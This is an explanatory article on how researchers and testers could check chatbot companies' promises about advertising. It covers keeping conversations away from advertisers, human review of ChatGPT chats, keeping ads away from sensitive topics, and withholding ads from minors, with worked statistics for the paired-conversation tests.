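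In 2021, engineers in Facebook's advertising business warned in an internal document that the company could not confidently promise to keep a given kind of data from being used for a given purpose. The news site Motherboard published the document the following year. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later built a system called Policy Zones that tracks data uses automatically, which its engineers described in 2024. Engineers attach a rule to a set of data, for instance that programs may use it for security but not for advertising. When a program reads the data, the system applies the same rule to whatever the program writes. The system can record or block attempts to use the data in a forbidden way.

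For a chatbot company, such a system could enforce a rule that nothing derived from a conversation may leave through an advertising connection. But it can follow only data that someone has labelled, and only through software that supports the labels. It also relies on engineers to decide when a result no longer needs the restriction. They could reasonably exempt a report with only the total number of clicks, but not a list of topics by user. The public account of how well Policy Zones works comes from Meta itself.

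Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from iPhones, is the best-known example of hardware-backed proof. Each server's chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software the server is running and signs it. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect. If Apple installed a version that copied requests to an advertiser, phones would not send requests to servers running it unless Apple also added that version to the log, where researchers could find it.

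The proof depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025 researchers, most of them at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, published an attack called TEE.fail on Intel and AMD server chips that produce similar proofs. They placed equipment costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and extracted keys that let them forge the signed results. They did not demonstrate the attack on Apple's chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which would stop most criminals but not necessarily the company that operates the servers, whose promise the proof is supposed to check.

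Hardware-backed proof also has to cover every server that handles the conversation data. A signed result from the server that runs ChatGPT's orchestrator would not verify the next server, which receives the search query. The signature would also be valid if the published code sent the query to an advertiser, which would break the promise to keep conversations from advertisers.

No chatbot company appears to have published an independent audit of its advertising promises. In January 2026, before the first ads ran, Hindustan Times noted that nobody had independently verified OpenAI's claims. A company may have commissioned a confidential audit since then, but outsiders can't give weight to unreleased findings.

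### People who read ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI can keep conversations from advertisers and still let contractors read them. The 404 Media article *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. Cox based the report on leaked internal documents and on prompts that 404 Media had seen.

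International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that reviewers of ChatGPT conversations summarise what the user was trying to do and rate several possible answers from one to seven. OpenAI uses the ratings to make ChatGPT flatter users less, among other things. Reviewers don't see usernames, but each conversation comes with a "user memories summary" describing the person's earlier use of ChatGPT and sometimes their location. In some conversations, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the exchange confidential.

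Before reviewers see a conversation, software called Privacy Filter removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledged that it can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations. A filter can recognise a phone number by its format, but "I'm the only vet on the island" looks like an ordinary sentence and may identify someone just as well. An inside auditor could plant a few hundred invented details of both kinds in conversations and count how many reach the reviewers.

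The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports that reviewers read chats to improve the model, and that Mercor organises them through a recruitment firm. This work does not break the promise to keep chats from advertisers, and nothing in the reporting suggests that advertisers receive the chats or the reviewers' summaries. An auditor should still find out where OpenAI stores the summaries, because a summary of what a user wanted would be as useful for choosing ads as for rating answers.

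Separate settings control ads and human review. Conversations on the Free, Plus and Pro plans are eligible for review by default, so someone who pays for Plus to avoid ads may still have their chats read. Review is off by default for business and education customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Turning review off does not withdraw earlier chats, and deleting a chat may not remove a copy already in a review dataset.

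When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever told users explicitly that contractors might read their prompts, OpenAI did not answer directly. After the article appeared, the company pointed to a page on its website saying that humans may review content to "improve model performance". Anthropic confirmed that people review Claude conversations for the same purpose. It said it does this only for users who have the model-improvement setting on, and first removes account identifiers such as email addresses, The Insider reported.

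The descriptions of both companies' safeguards also come from the companies themselves. To check them, an auditor would need a log of every conversation that a person opened, showing that person's role, their reason for opening it, and the user's settings at the time. If anyone had opened a conversation from a user who had the setting off, the company would need to explain why. The access might be legitimate, since OpenAI also has people review chats for safety, which Tom's Hardware describes as separate from Project Lily.

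## Testing whether ads stay away from health, politics and other sensitive topics

Users can see a misplaced ad on their own screens, so anyone with a free ChatGPT account can test, without OpenAI's help, whether ads stay away from sensitive topics as the company promises. The tester holds conversations on sensitive subjects and similar ones on harmless subjects, then compares the ads. The harder parts are choosing conversations that give a fair comparison and working out what it means when no ad appears.

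### Choosing the topics

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026, version of 20 November) lists many more sensitive topics than the three examples on the help page. OpenAI excludes conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and about grief, loneliness, relationship distress, unstable housing, urgent legal trouble and serious financial hardship. It also excludes conversations in which a user has become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT. A second list, meant partly to protect advertisers' reputations, includes political campaigning, contentious social issues, gambling, weapons and disasters.

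OpenAI's ad policy is looser on health in general than its launch announcement. In April OpenAI added that medical, legal and financial advice were "no longer categorically blocked" from ads, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, and a spokesperson confirmed the change. Search Engine Journal noted in August that OpenAI had updated the announcement three times without changing its sentence about keeping ads away from health. A tester should therefore judge each ad against all three texts, because they conflict on some conversations.

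| What the user writes | Launch announcement | Help page | Ad policy of 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was diagnosed with epilepsy last week" | No ads | No ads | No ads |
| "How do epilepsy drugs work?" | No ads | Ads possible | Ads possible |
| "Write a leaflet for my candidate" | No ads | No ads | No ads |
| "Compare the two parties' tax plans" | No ads | No ads | Unclear |
| "I'm about to be evicted" | Unclear | Unclear | No ads |
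| "Which team should I bet on?" | Unclear | Unclear | No ads |

Testers can also draw topics from European privacy law, which gives special protection to data about religion, ethnic origin, trade union membership and sexual orientation, as well as health and political opinions. Someone who asks for a baptism present for their daughter reveals a religion, but OpenAI's placement rules don't clearly rule out ads in that chat. These additional topics are worth testing, but the tester should report them separately because an ad in such a chat would not break OpenAI's promise.

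Testers can also start from the harm an ad might do. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered an imaginary chatbot that sells ads based on intimate disclosures. They worried that it would show casino promotions to people who had admitted a gambling problem and predatory loans to people in debt. They measured nothing, but their examples suggest which ads to look for in test conversations about gambling or debt.

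### Writing the conversations in pairs

A sensitive chat may have no ad simply because no advertiser wanted to appear there, as when someone writes that they can't stop crying and isn't looking to buy anything. Each sensitive test conversation therefore needs to include a request that advertisers would pay to appear beside, and to be compared with a neutral conversation that includes the same request.

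For example, one chat could begin, "My mother died on Sunday. I need a black dress for the funeral, under $100." The matching chat could begin, "My cousin is getting married on Sunday. I need a blue dress for the wedding, under $100." Clothing shops have a reason to bid on both. If many such pairs produce ads in the wedding chats and none in the funeral chats, OpenAI's filter is the most likely explanation.

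The sensitive prompt in each pair can be direct or indirect. A direct prompt names the condition, as in "I have bipolar disorder". An indirect one might ask for a good decaffeinated coffee because the user has started taking lithium, a common treatment for the disorder. A filter that looked only for illness names would miss the second prompt. Some companies rely on keywords. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that auditors of TikTok checked that its system automatically blocked ads containing forbidden keywords. Indirect prompts test OpenAI's claim that it considers the content and context of a conversation.

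In a longer chat, a user can reveal something sensitive and ask for a product later. The tester writes versions of this chat with one, five and twenty harmless messages in between. If ads appear after five messages but not after one, the filter may be checking only the latest part of the chat.

OpenAI also says that ads may still appear when a sensitive topic is mentioned only in passing, and that presenting the topic as fiction or education does not automatically allow them. A dinner-menu request that mentions a diabetic guest is a poor test of the promise, since OpenAI could defend showing an ad there. A better test is a conversation in which a user asks for help with "a story" that is plainly about their own drinking.

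The prompts should read like messages people actually send. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of shopping advice, used 117 questions written by real users. Volunteers could similarly supply wording for sensitive chats, with identifying details removed.

### Running the chats

Every account in the test must be able to receive ads, and in February OpenAI was showing them to only some of the people who qualified. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reports that when a reporter asked ChatGPT about the missing ads, OpenAI said the chatbot's answer was wrong. Instead of asking ChatGPT, the tester should run harmless shopping chats on each account until an ad appears, and leave those chats out of the final count.

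The two halves of a pair should run on the same day, in separate new chats, with a coin toss deciding which goes first. The tester also needs a fresh measurement of the normal ad rate, because published figures vary enormously:

- about one in five of the 500 questions in WIRED's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions*;
- 47.7 percent in late May, according to Writesonic, which sells marketing tools as well as its writing assistant;
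- about 13 percent of more than 400,000 responses, as Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reported in June for another marketing firm, Evertune, with a low of 6.7 percent for prompts about games.

These figures show that a tester could make the filter look good or bad by choosing the wrong baseline. They come from different prompts, so they aren't evidence of a trend.

Test results can also depend on location. In August, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published an audit of ChatGPT ads that used 91 test accounts representing people of different incomes and races. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that accounts linked to richer neighbourhoods received fewer ads, with each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplying the odds of an ad by 0.98. If that pattern held across a $50,000 gap,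 the odds would fall to about 36 percent of their original value (0.98⁵⁰). A tester who ran the sensitive chats from a richer area than the neutral ones could mistake this difference for a working filter.

Test accounts also raise a legal problem. Researchers often hide that their accounts are fake so that a platform treats them like any others, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses the obstacles this creates. Having volunteers use their own accounts avoids false identities, but researchers then have less control over the chat histories.

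For every message, the tester records whether an ad appeared, along with its text, advertiser, link and position in the chat. A menu on each ad includes "About this ad", where OpenAI gives a reason for showing it. The History and Topics page in the account's ad settings lists the ads a user has seen and the topics OpenAI uses to make ads more relevant. The tester saves both, although they are OpenAI's own account of its system and may leave things out.

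### What zero ads can establish

Suppose a tester runs 300 pairs of conversations, each pair on a different account. No ad appears in the 300 sensitive chats, while 60 of the 300 neutral chats have one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

If a test of 300 sensitive chats finds no ads, a rule of thumb puts the rate of ads in such chats below about 1 percent (3 ÷ 300). At ten million sensitive chats a day, up to about 100,000 could still contain ads.

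The neutral chats provide a baseline for measuring the filter's effect. Their ad rate was 60 ÷ 300, or 20 percent, so sensitive chats carry ads at no more than about a twentieth of the normal rate. The count of 60 is partly due to chance, but allowing for that barely changes the result. If the true ratio were exactly one twentieth, sensitive chats would have 5 ads for every 100 in neutral chats, and the chance of all 60 ads appearing in neutral chats would be (100 ÷ 105)⁶⁰, or about 5 percent.

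Suppose that only three of the neutral chats had ads. The 1 percent limit would still hold, but it would be almost no evidence that a filter was working. If OpenAI had no filter, all three ads would still appear in the neutral half by chance one time in eight.

The August audit found 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations, or fewer than 3 per 100. At that rate, 300 neutral chats would produce eight or nine ads. Finding no ads in the sensitive half would then show only that sensitive chats carry ads at less than about 45 percent of the rate in neutral chats. To match the evidence in the example, the tester would need about 2,100 neutral chats and as many sensitive ones. Fewer chats would be needed if the tester chose requests that attract many advertisers, or bought an ad that suits both halves of a pair.

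An overall result can also hide a failure on one topic. If 30 of the 300 sensitive chats concern grief and none of those 30 shows an ad, the upper limit on the ad rate for grief is still about 10 percent. The limits also apply only to the kinds of conversation the tester wrote, which may be easier to recognise as sensitive than what people write when they are upset.

A single ad in the 300 sensitive chats would break the promise and raise the upper limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. OpenAI expects some failures. Its ad policy says that "no review system is perfect" and describes how the company investigates ads that break its rules. Users don't know how often failures happen, and OpenAI has much better data for estimating this than any outsider.

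### Why many chats on one account count for less

The rule of 3 divided by *n* assumes that the chats are independent, but chats on the same account share a location, a history and whichever version of the ad system OpenAI is testing on that user. The system might also treat an account with dozens of chats about illness differently from an account with only one.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of chats by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of chats per account. The correlation ρ is 0 if chats on one account are no more alike than chats on different accounts, and 1 if all chats on an account have the same outcome.

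For example, if ρ is 0.2 and the tester runs 300 sensitive chats on ten accounts, *m* is 30 and the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 300 chats give about as much information as 44 independent ones, so the upper limit on the ad rate rises from 1 percent to about 7 percent. Spreading the same 300 chats over thirty accounts lowers the limit to about 3 percent. The tester can roughly estimate ρ from the neutral chats, which show whether ads cluster on certain accounts.

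### A chat that becomes sensitive later

A user asks for running shoes and gets an ad for a shoe shop. In the next message they explain that their doctor recommended running for their depression. The ad is now directly above a sensitive message, but the chat contained nothing sensitive when OpenAI placed the ad.

Counting this as a breach would require OpenAI to predict what users will say next. It is fairer to judge each ad by the messages that came before it and to report ads like this one separately. The tester should then continue the chat, because any new ad after the mention of depression would count as a breach. It also helps to close the chat and reopen it the next day. OpenAI has the whole conversation by then, so if it shows the old ad again or adds a new one, it can't claim that the user had not yet mentioned depression.

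### Ads that draw on an earlier sensitive chat

OpenAI's engineers say that personalised ads draw only on nonsensitive information from past chats. Comparing two groups of accounts can settle whether this is true. Looking at one account is not enough, because an ad for blood-sugar monitors might appear there for many reasons.

The tester opens 40 accounts and turns on personalisation and the setting "Past chats and memory" in each. The tester then discusses a new diabetes diagnosis on 20 accounts picked at random, and houseplants on the other 20. A few days later, the tester has the same harmless conversations on all 40 and counts how many accounts an ad for a diabetes product appears on.

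Suppose 9 accounts in the diabetes group see such an ad and only 1 in the houseplant group does. If the earlier chats made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in that direction would occur about once in 240 tests. Counting accounts rather than ads avoids the problem of repeated chats. The tester can then repeat the experiment with "Past chats and memory" turned off. If the difference disappears, the earlier chats probably caused it.

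A third group should discuss something harmless that advertisers like, such as buying a bicycle. If that group later sees bicycle ads while the diabetes group sees nothing related to diabetes, OpenAI is probably excluding the diagnosis. If neither group sees related ads, personalisation may not have been working. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that personalisation doesn't start in some accounts until the user agrees to it, so the tester has to agree first.

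A tester may get an answer sooner from the History and Topics page. Finding "diabetes" listed there as a topic used for ads would contradict the engineers' statement, even if no diabetes ad was ever shown.

A company could also infer a sensitive fact from ordinary statements. If a user asks about nausea, cots and maternity jeans, it could infer that she is pregnant even though she hasn't said so. *Beyond the Checkbox* points out that auditors of European platforms face the same problem, since a ban on using sensitive data also covers what a system infers from ordinary data. A test for this could use another group of accounts that mention only indirect clues.

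The groups of accounts must behave alike except in their chats. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok ads, used 24 automated accounts that imitated patterns in data donated by real users. It varied the price of the device and the user's age and gender, and a separate experiment compared scrolling, liking, commenting and sharing. An account's behavior was important relative to its owner's apparent identity. In the ChatGPT test, an account that clicked more ads than the others could therefore distort the comparison.

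This design can also test Meta's promise not to base ads on sensitive conversations with Meta AI. The tester would hold the chats in Meta AI, then scroll through the same number of Facebook or Instagram posts in every account. The accounts must be outside the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, where Meta does not use AI chats for ads, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). Meta's policy also covers voice conversations, so some test chats should be spoken.

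### Health and finance ads beside ordinary chats

OpenAI's rules can allow an ad for a dentist beside a chat about holidays, even though the ad may look suspicious. In the United States, OpenAI may approve advertisers that sell dental care, health insurance, medical tests, credit cards or personal loans, among other things.

Other ads break OpenAI's rules wherever they appear. OpenAI bans ads for debt settlement and diet pills in every country, and generally bans ads for medical services outside the United States. A tester in Britain who sees an ad for a hospital has probably found a failure in the review of advertisers, and should record it separately. Whether an ad breaks the rules also depends on the date. In August, according to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's detailed rules still prohibited ads for legal advice. By 20 November, OpenAI allowed them from licensed professionals in the United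 States.

Ads can also appear beside unrelated chats by chance. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026), a study for the marketing-software firm SE Ranking, compared each ad's text with the prompt it appeared beside and with randomly chosen prompts. About one ad in seven matched its own prompt no better than a random one. The comparison site BestMoney was the leading advertiser for both insurance and pets. A single finance ad beside a chat about a dog is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI has used an earlier chat about debt, which only the comparison between groups of accounts can show.

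### Disagreement over what is political

OpenAI defines political ads more broadly than political conversations. It bans ads that take a side on taxes, climate policy or immigration enforcement. Its placement rules keep ads out of conversations involving political "advocacy, persuasion, campaigning, or mobilization", and out of those about contentious social issues. A user who asks how a carbon tax works is discussing public policy without campaigning for anything, so OpenAI could cite its rules to justify either showing ads in that conversation or withholding them.

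To make the results harder to dispute, the tester can ask several people to label every chat as political or not before they learn which ones had ads. Someone who knows a chat had an ad may be too quick to call it political. The main result should use only the chats on which everyone agreed. Ads beside the disputed chats are still worth publishing, because they show which borderline chats OpenAI allows ads beside in practice.

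Errors can also follow a pattern. In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) tested how Facebook and Google enforced their political advertising rules during the 2018 US election. Their software generated ads, volunteers posted 477 of them, and the team found systematic errors in the companies' decisions. The same method would work for conversations, with software writing hundreds of requests for campaign leaflets that differ only in the party, the office or the issue. If ads appeared beside leaflets for local candidates but never beside leaflets for national ones, the filter would have a specific gap that OpenAI could fix.

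Political interests are harder to control in tests of delayed use. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, had to drop politics from its analysis because a minor's account and an adult's had both drifted into narrow feeds with a lot of AI-generated satire and videos about Pakistani politics. ChatGPT has no such feed, but its memory could carry one political chat into later ones, so each account should receive only one political treatment.

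### What the published tests have measured

No systematic test of OpenAI's promise to keep ads in ChatGPT away from sensitive topics appears to have been published. The August audit examined income and race, and Communicate Online's account of it includes no results for health or politics. The closest measurement comes from SE Ranking, which ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July 2026, about 2,500 in each of 20 categories, and recorded every ad. ChatGPT showed ads beside 25.94 percent of all prompts, 28.69 percent of those about healthcare, and 28.76 percent of those about news and politics.

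These figures show that OpenAI was not blocking health as a whole, which fits the change it made in April, but they don't show that it broke its current promise. As Search Engine Journal noted, SE Ranking did not publish its prompts, and shopping questions about healthcare differ from conversations about a person's own illness. Many of the politics prompts asked about newspaper subscriptions. SE Ranking also sells a tool for tracking these ads, so it has an interest in making them look important. Shopping questions are also a small part of ChatGPT use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* cites a 2025 measurement that put requests for product and service recommendations at roughly 2 percent of conversations.

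In a separate collection on 30 June, SE Ranking found ads beside only 2.64 percent of healthcare searches in Google's AI Mode. Search Engine Journal called the comparison with ChatGPT loose, partly because SE Ranking had chosen the searches for their ability to trigger ads on Google. But that choice should have raised Google's figure, so it can't explain the low rate. The company's policy is a more likely reason. Google's May 2025 announcement of ads in AI Mode left out healthcare, according to IQVIA's *AI advertising is coming to healthcare* (2026). The low rate suggests that a company can keep most ads away from a whole subject if it chooses to, though it doesn't show how well Google recognises personal disclosures.

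*Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) reports a simpler test, in which a test user searched the App Store for terms related to health, sexuality and religion. The first result was an ad on the same subject. This happened with personalised ads turned off, and turning off personalised recommendations as well made no difference. The ads responded to the current search, so they are comparable to ChatGPT's contextual ads. The test doesn't show whether Apple stores these searches for later use.

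SE Ranking could test OpenAI's promise by running each healthcare prompt from its study twice, the second time with a personal health detail added. For example, one version would ask for the best blood-pressure monitor, and the other would add that the user had a stroke in May. At July's rate, 2,500 original prompts would produce about 717 ads. If the personal versions produced none, and the firm had spread the prompts over enough accounts, it could conclude that ads appear in those chats at less than about half a percent of the normal rate.

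## Testing whether minors see ads

Testing whether minors see ads is harder than testing whether ads appear in conversations about sensitive topics. A tester can write a message about grief and know its topic, but the tester is usually an adult, and OpenAI often has to guess a user's age. OpenAI promises only that accounts it has identified as belonging to people under 18 carry no ads.

Suppose 5 million accounts belong to minors and OpenAI identifies 90 percent of them (both numbers are invented). Even if OpenAI never shows ads to those 4.5 million accounts, the other 500,000 could still see them. A tester therefore has to find out both whether identified accounts get ads and how many minors OpenAI mistakes for adults.

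### How OpenAI decides that a user is under 18

New ChatGPT users state their age when they open an account, and those who say they are 13 to 17 get ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study features that OpenAI added to the ordinary app in August 2026. OpenAI does not allow younger children to use ChatGPT, but it relies on the age people give. According to the watchdog group Common Sense Media's report *ChatGPT for Teens*, the group's testers opened accounts with stated ages from 13 to 19, and OpenAI never asked them for proof.

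Age prediction is meant to identify minors who claim to be adults. OpenAI began introducing it on 20 January 2026, and the European Union was due to follow some weeks later (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). The model uses signals such as hours of use, topics, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age.

Age predictions can change, so OpenAI may reclassify an account as a teenager's after months of treating it as an adult's. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and OpenAI applies the teen restrictions and stops showing ads in the account.

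An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID, or both. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI warns that verification isn't available for every account, and that its mobile apps mistakenly show the option to some people who can't use it.

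OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account after a successful check. This keeps adults from being repeatedly mistaken for minors, but if a sixteen-year-old passed the selfie check as an adult, the error could become permanent because age prediction would not run again.

OpenAI uses age information and age prediction to decide who sees ads, so parental controls matter less here. A parent can link their account to a teenager's and manage some settings, but a teenager with no linked parent should see no more ads than one whose parent has set up every control.

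Users can see how OpenAI has classified them by opening Settings, then Account, then Age. If an ad appears in a teenager's account, this setting shows whether OpenAI had classified the user as an adult or showed the ad despite classifying them as a minor, so outsiders don't always need OpenAI's records to distinguish the two cases. The tester should record the setting and the ad within a few minutes of each other, because the classification can change and the ad system might take time to reflect the change.

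### What is known about the errors

OpenAI does not appear to have published an error rate. The only figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Journal reported that the system had at times classified about 12 percent of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its model performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

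Multiplying the two numbers gives 12 million minors a week, but that isn't an estimate of how many could see ads. Some of those minors told OpenAI their real age, so it didn't need the model to recognise them. Others had ad-free paid plans or lived in countries where OpenAI had not launched ads. The 12 percent figure also comes from an early period, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the model.

The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen mode and objected to giving up privacy to get out. These complaints show that the error happens but not how often, since adults the model classified correctly had no reason to complain.

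### Accounts that state an age under 18

The simplest test checks whether OpenAI withholds ads from users whose stated age is under 18. In a country where ChatGPT carries ads, the tester opens free accounts with stated ages of 13, 15 and 17 and checks the Age setting on each. The tester pairs each account with another free account that has the same location but a stated age of 30. From both accounts, the tester then makes the same requests, such as for running shoes or a birthday present, that often bring up ads when adults make them. If many ads appear on the adult accounts and none on the teenagers' accounts, the rule against showing ads to minors is probably working.

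Common Sense Media ran part of this test and found no ads in free accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Its description doesn't mention asking the same questions from adult accounts, so it is hard to tell how many ads an adult would have seen. The testers also found that personalised ads, personalised marketing and marketing measurement were on by default in the teenagers' accounts, which suggests that these accounts started with the same defaults as an adult's. A tester should repeat the check whenever OpenAI changes its ad system, and record the browser's traffic to see whether identifiers from these accounts still reach marketing partners.

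*The DSA's Blind Spot* tested TikTok with matched pairs of automated accounts, one posing as an adult and the other as a minor with the same interests. The minors' accounts received fewer formal ads, and the study found no sign that TikTok had chosen those ads by profiling the minors, which EU law forbids. But most of the commercial content shown to the minors' accounts fell outside the law's definition of an ad, which depends on how payment is arranged. This content, only some of it labeled as promotion, closely matched the minors' interests.

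A test of ChatGPT could have the same gap. In the 13-year-olds' accounts, Common Sense Media often saw product recommendations with photos, prices and links to shops. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and a recommendation that no business paid for doesn't break the promise. The tester should still count recommendations separately in both halves of each pair. If the recommendations in teenagers' accounts were mainly for brands that advertise to adults, the tester would have reason to ask OpenAI whether those brands pay for them.

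A tester can also check that ads don't start before age 18 by opening an account for an invented user who will turn 18 in a month and recording when the first ad appears.

No child takes part in this test, so the ethical risks are small. But the tester gives a false age, and terms of service usually require accurate registration information, so OpenAI could close the accounts. Asking OpenAI for permission first would solve that problem but let it treat the accounts differently. Common Sense Media instead showed OpenAI a draft after testing and corrected factual errors before publication.

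However many clean results it produces, this test says nothing about teenagers who claim to be adults.

### Adults who behave like teenagers

To test age prediction, an investigator registers as an adult and uses ChatGPT the way a teenager might. Common Sense Media did this in September 2026 with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, during and after school hours, its testers asked about locker combinations, puberty, summer camps, middle-school homework and getting lifts from their parents. They sent 982 prompts in more than 160 chats, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*.

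None of the accounts moved to the teen mode, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT repeated that age in its replies. OpenAI had told Fortune (2025) that it would default to the under-18 experience when it could not confidently confirm a user's age. In these tests, stating an age of 13 in the chat did not trigger that default.

The result is serious evidence against age prediction, but it doesn't show that ads reached minors. At least one of the accounts had the Plus plan, which has no ads. It is reasonable to infer that a real 13-year-old with the same history on the free plan could have seen ads.

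OpenAI could also object that the testers were adults, so the model classified them correctly. Adults imitating children may choose the right topics but still type, pause and return to the app like adults. The accounts were also new, and some of the signals build up over time, so a one-week test can't show whether the model would have classified the accounts differently after two months.

A longer test could answer part of this objection. The tester would open free accounts with a stated age of 25 and randomly divide them into two groups, using one as teenagers would and the other as adults would. The test would run for at least two months, with the same occasional shopping requests in both groups. The tester would check the Age setting every day, because how soon it changes matters as much as whether it changes. Some of the adult accounts should imitate parents and teachers, who also ask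 about middle-school homework and could easily be mistaken for minors.

For the accounts that behave like teenagers, the Age setting and the ads together give four possible results.

| Age setting | Ads | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | None | Prediction worked, and OpenAI probably acted on it |
| Under 18 | At least one | OpenAI broke its promise, unless the ad came before the change |
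| 18 or older | At least one | The model missed the teenage behaviour, which the promise as worded allows |
| 18 or older | None | Very little, unless the adult group saw ads after the same requests |

Giving a false age raises the same problem with terms of service as before. Testers should also avoid inventing a crisis to make an account look young. People at OpenAI review some chats for safety, and a made-up suicide threat could distract them from a real one. Chats about homework, sports and school friendships are enough to test ads.

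Common Sense Media, which is behind the published test, has interests of its own. It sponsored California's new law on chatbots and children, and its testing institute gets some of its money from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it evaluates, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. OpenAI disputes the report, and told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). That could explain missing alerts to parents, but neither age prediction nor the absence of ads depends on a linked parent.

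### Recordings from real families

Measuring how well the model recognises teenagers requires testing it with real teenagers. Researchers could recruit families, confirm each child's age with a parent, and ask the teenager for their Age setting, their plan, and the list of past ads in ChatGPT's ad settings. An illustration in OpenAI's launch announcement shows this list with the brand and time of each ad. The researchers would not need to see any conversations. They should not collect the list of topics that OpenAI uses to choose ads, because it could reveal what the teenager had discussed.

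Screenshots are easy to edit. A short screen recording in which the teenager opens each page is more convincing, and a video call with the researcher is better still.

Suppose 200 teenagers take part and 20 of their accounts are labeled as adult. The estimated miss rate is 10 percent, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95 percent range runs from about 6 to 14 percent. In the example with 5 million accounts, that would be 300,000 to 700,000 minors eligible for ads. With 2,000 teenagers and the same miss rate, the range would narrow to about 8.7 to 11.3 percent.

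These ranges account only for chance. Families who volunteer for an online safety study may have made sure their children registered with their real ages. A fifteen-year-old who hides a ChatGPT account from their parents will not take part, and is more likely than most to have given a false age. The true miss rate could therefore be well above the estimate.

Both the parent and the teenager have to consent, and the teenager should be able to refuse without giving the parent a reason. Researchers also need to decide in advance what to do when they find a fifteen-year-old with an adult account. Telling the parents could protect the child from adult content, but it would expose something the child may have shown the researchers in confidence. The consent form should explain whether the researchers will tell the parents.

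Researchers should never ask a child to open an account with a false age, or to keep one open so the study can collect more ads. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, so getting the parent's written consent also helps meet its terms. Children under 13 should not use ChatGPT for the study.

### Ads for people who have not logged in

The week OpenAI launched ads, a company spokesperson told AdExchanger that the next round of testing would include logged-out users. When ads reached those users in April, AdExchanger noted that OpenAI had not officially announced the change and that its website was inconsistent. OpenAI described the ads for logged-out users as "appropriate for all ages" in one passage, but said in another that these users would not get any.

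OpenAI now shows ads with mature content only to eligible people who have logged in. But a teenager whose account has no ads could start seeing ads by logging out, because OpenAI would then have no account to classify.

A tester can use two browsers to check whether OpenAI uses a teenager's earlier login to protect them from ads after they log out. In one browser, the tester logs in to an account with a stated age of 16, then logs out. The other browser has never been logged in to any account. The tester then asks for shopping advice in both. If both show ads at about the same rate, OpenAI is probably not using the earlier login. That would not break its promise, but OpenAI may be able to do better, since the identifiers that Buchodi found for logged-out users lasted for weeks.

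To test whether the ads suit all audiences, the tester collects a few hundred from clean browsers, including some shown after the user wrote "I'm 13". The tester also saves the pages the ads link to, since a harmless picture can lead to a site meant for adults. Several people then judge these ads and ads from logged-in adult accounts against a standard the tester wrote beforehand, without knowing which group each ad came from. If they find mature ads only in the adult accounts, OpenAI's restriction is probably working. If they find none in either group, there may have been no mature ads to block.

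This test causes the fewest ethical problems because it needs no child and no false birth date. Even the message "I'm 13" is useful in only some of the chats.

### What OpenAI would have to disclose

OpenAI could publish the number of ads it has shown to accounts identified as minors', and the number could truthfully be zero. But if each of the 500,000 unidentified minors in the example saw two ads a week, a million ads a week would reach minors. To settle the matter, OpenAI would also have to disclose:

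- how many accounts on the Free and Go plans it estimates belong to minors, and how it made the estimate;
- what share of those accounts it identifies, with separate figures for stated age and prediction, for younger and older teenagers, and for each country, since it uses prediction only "where available";
- how long identification takes, and how many ads an account typically shows before it moves to the teen mode;
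- what share of adults the model classifies as minors;
- how many ads it shows to people who have not logged in.

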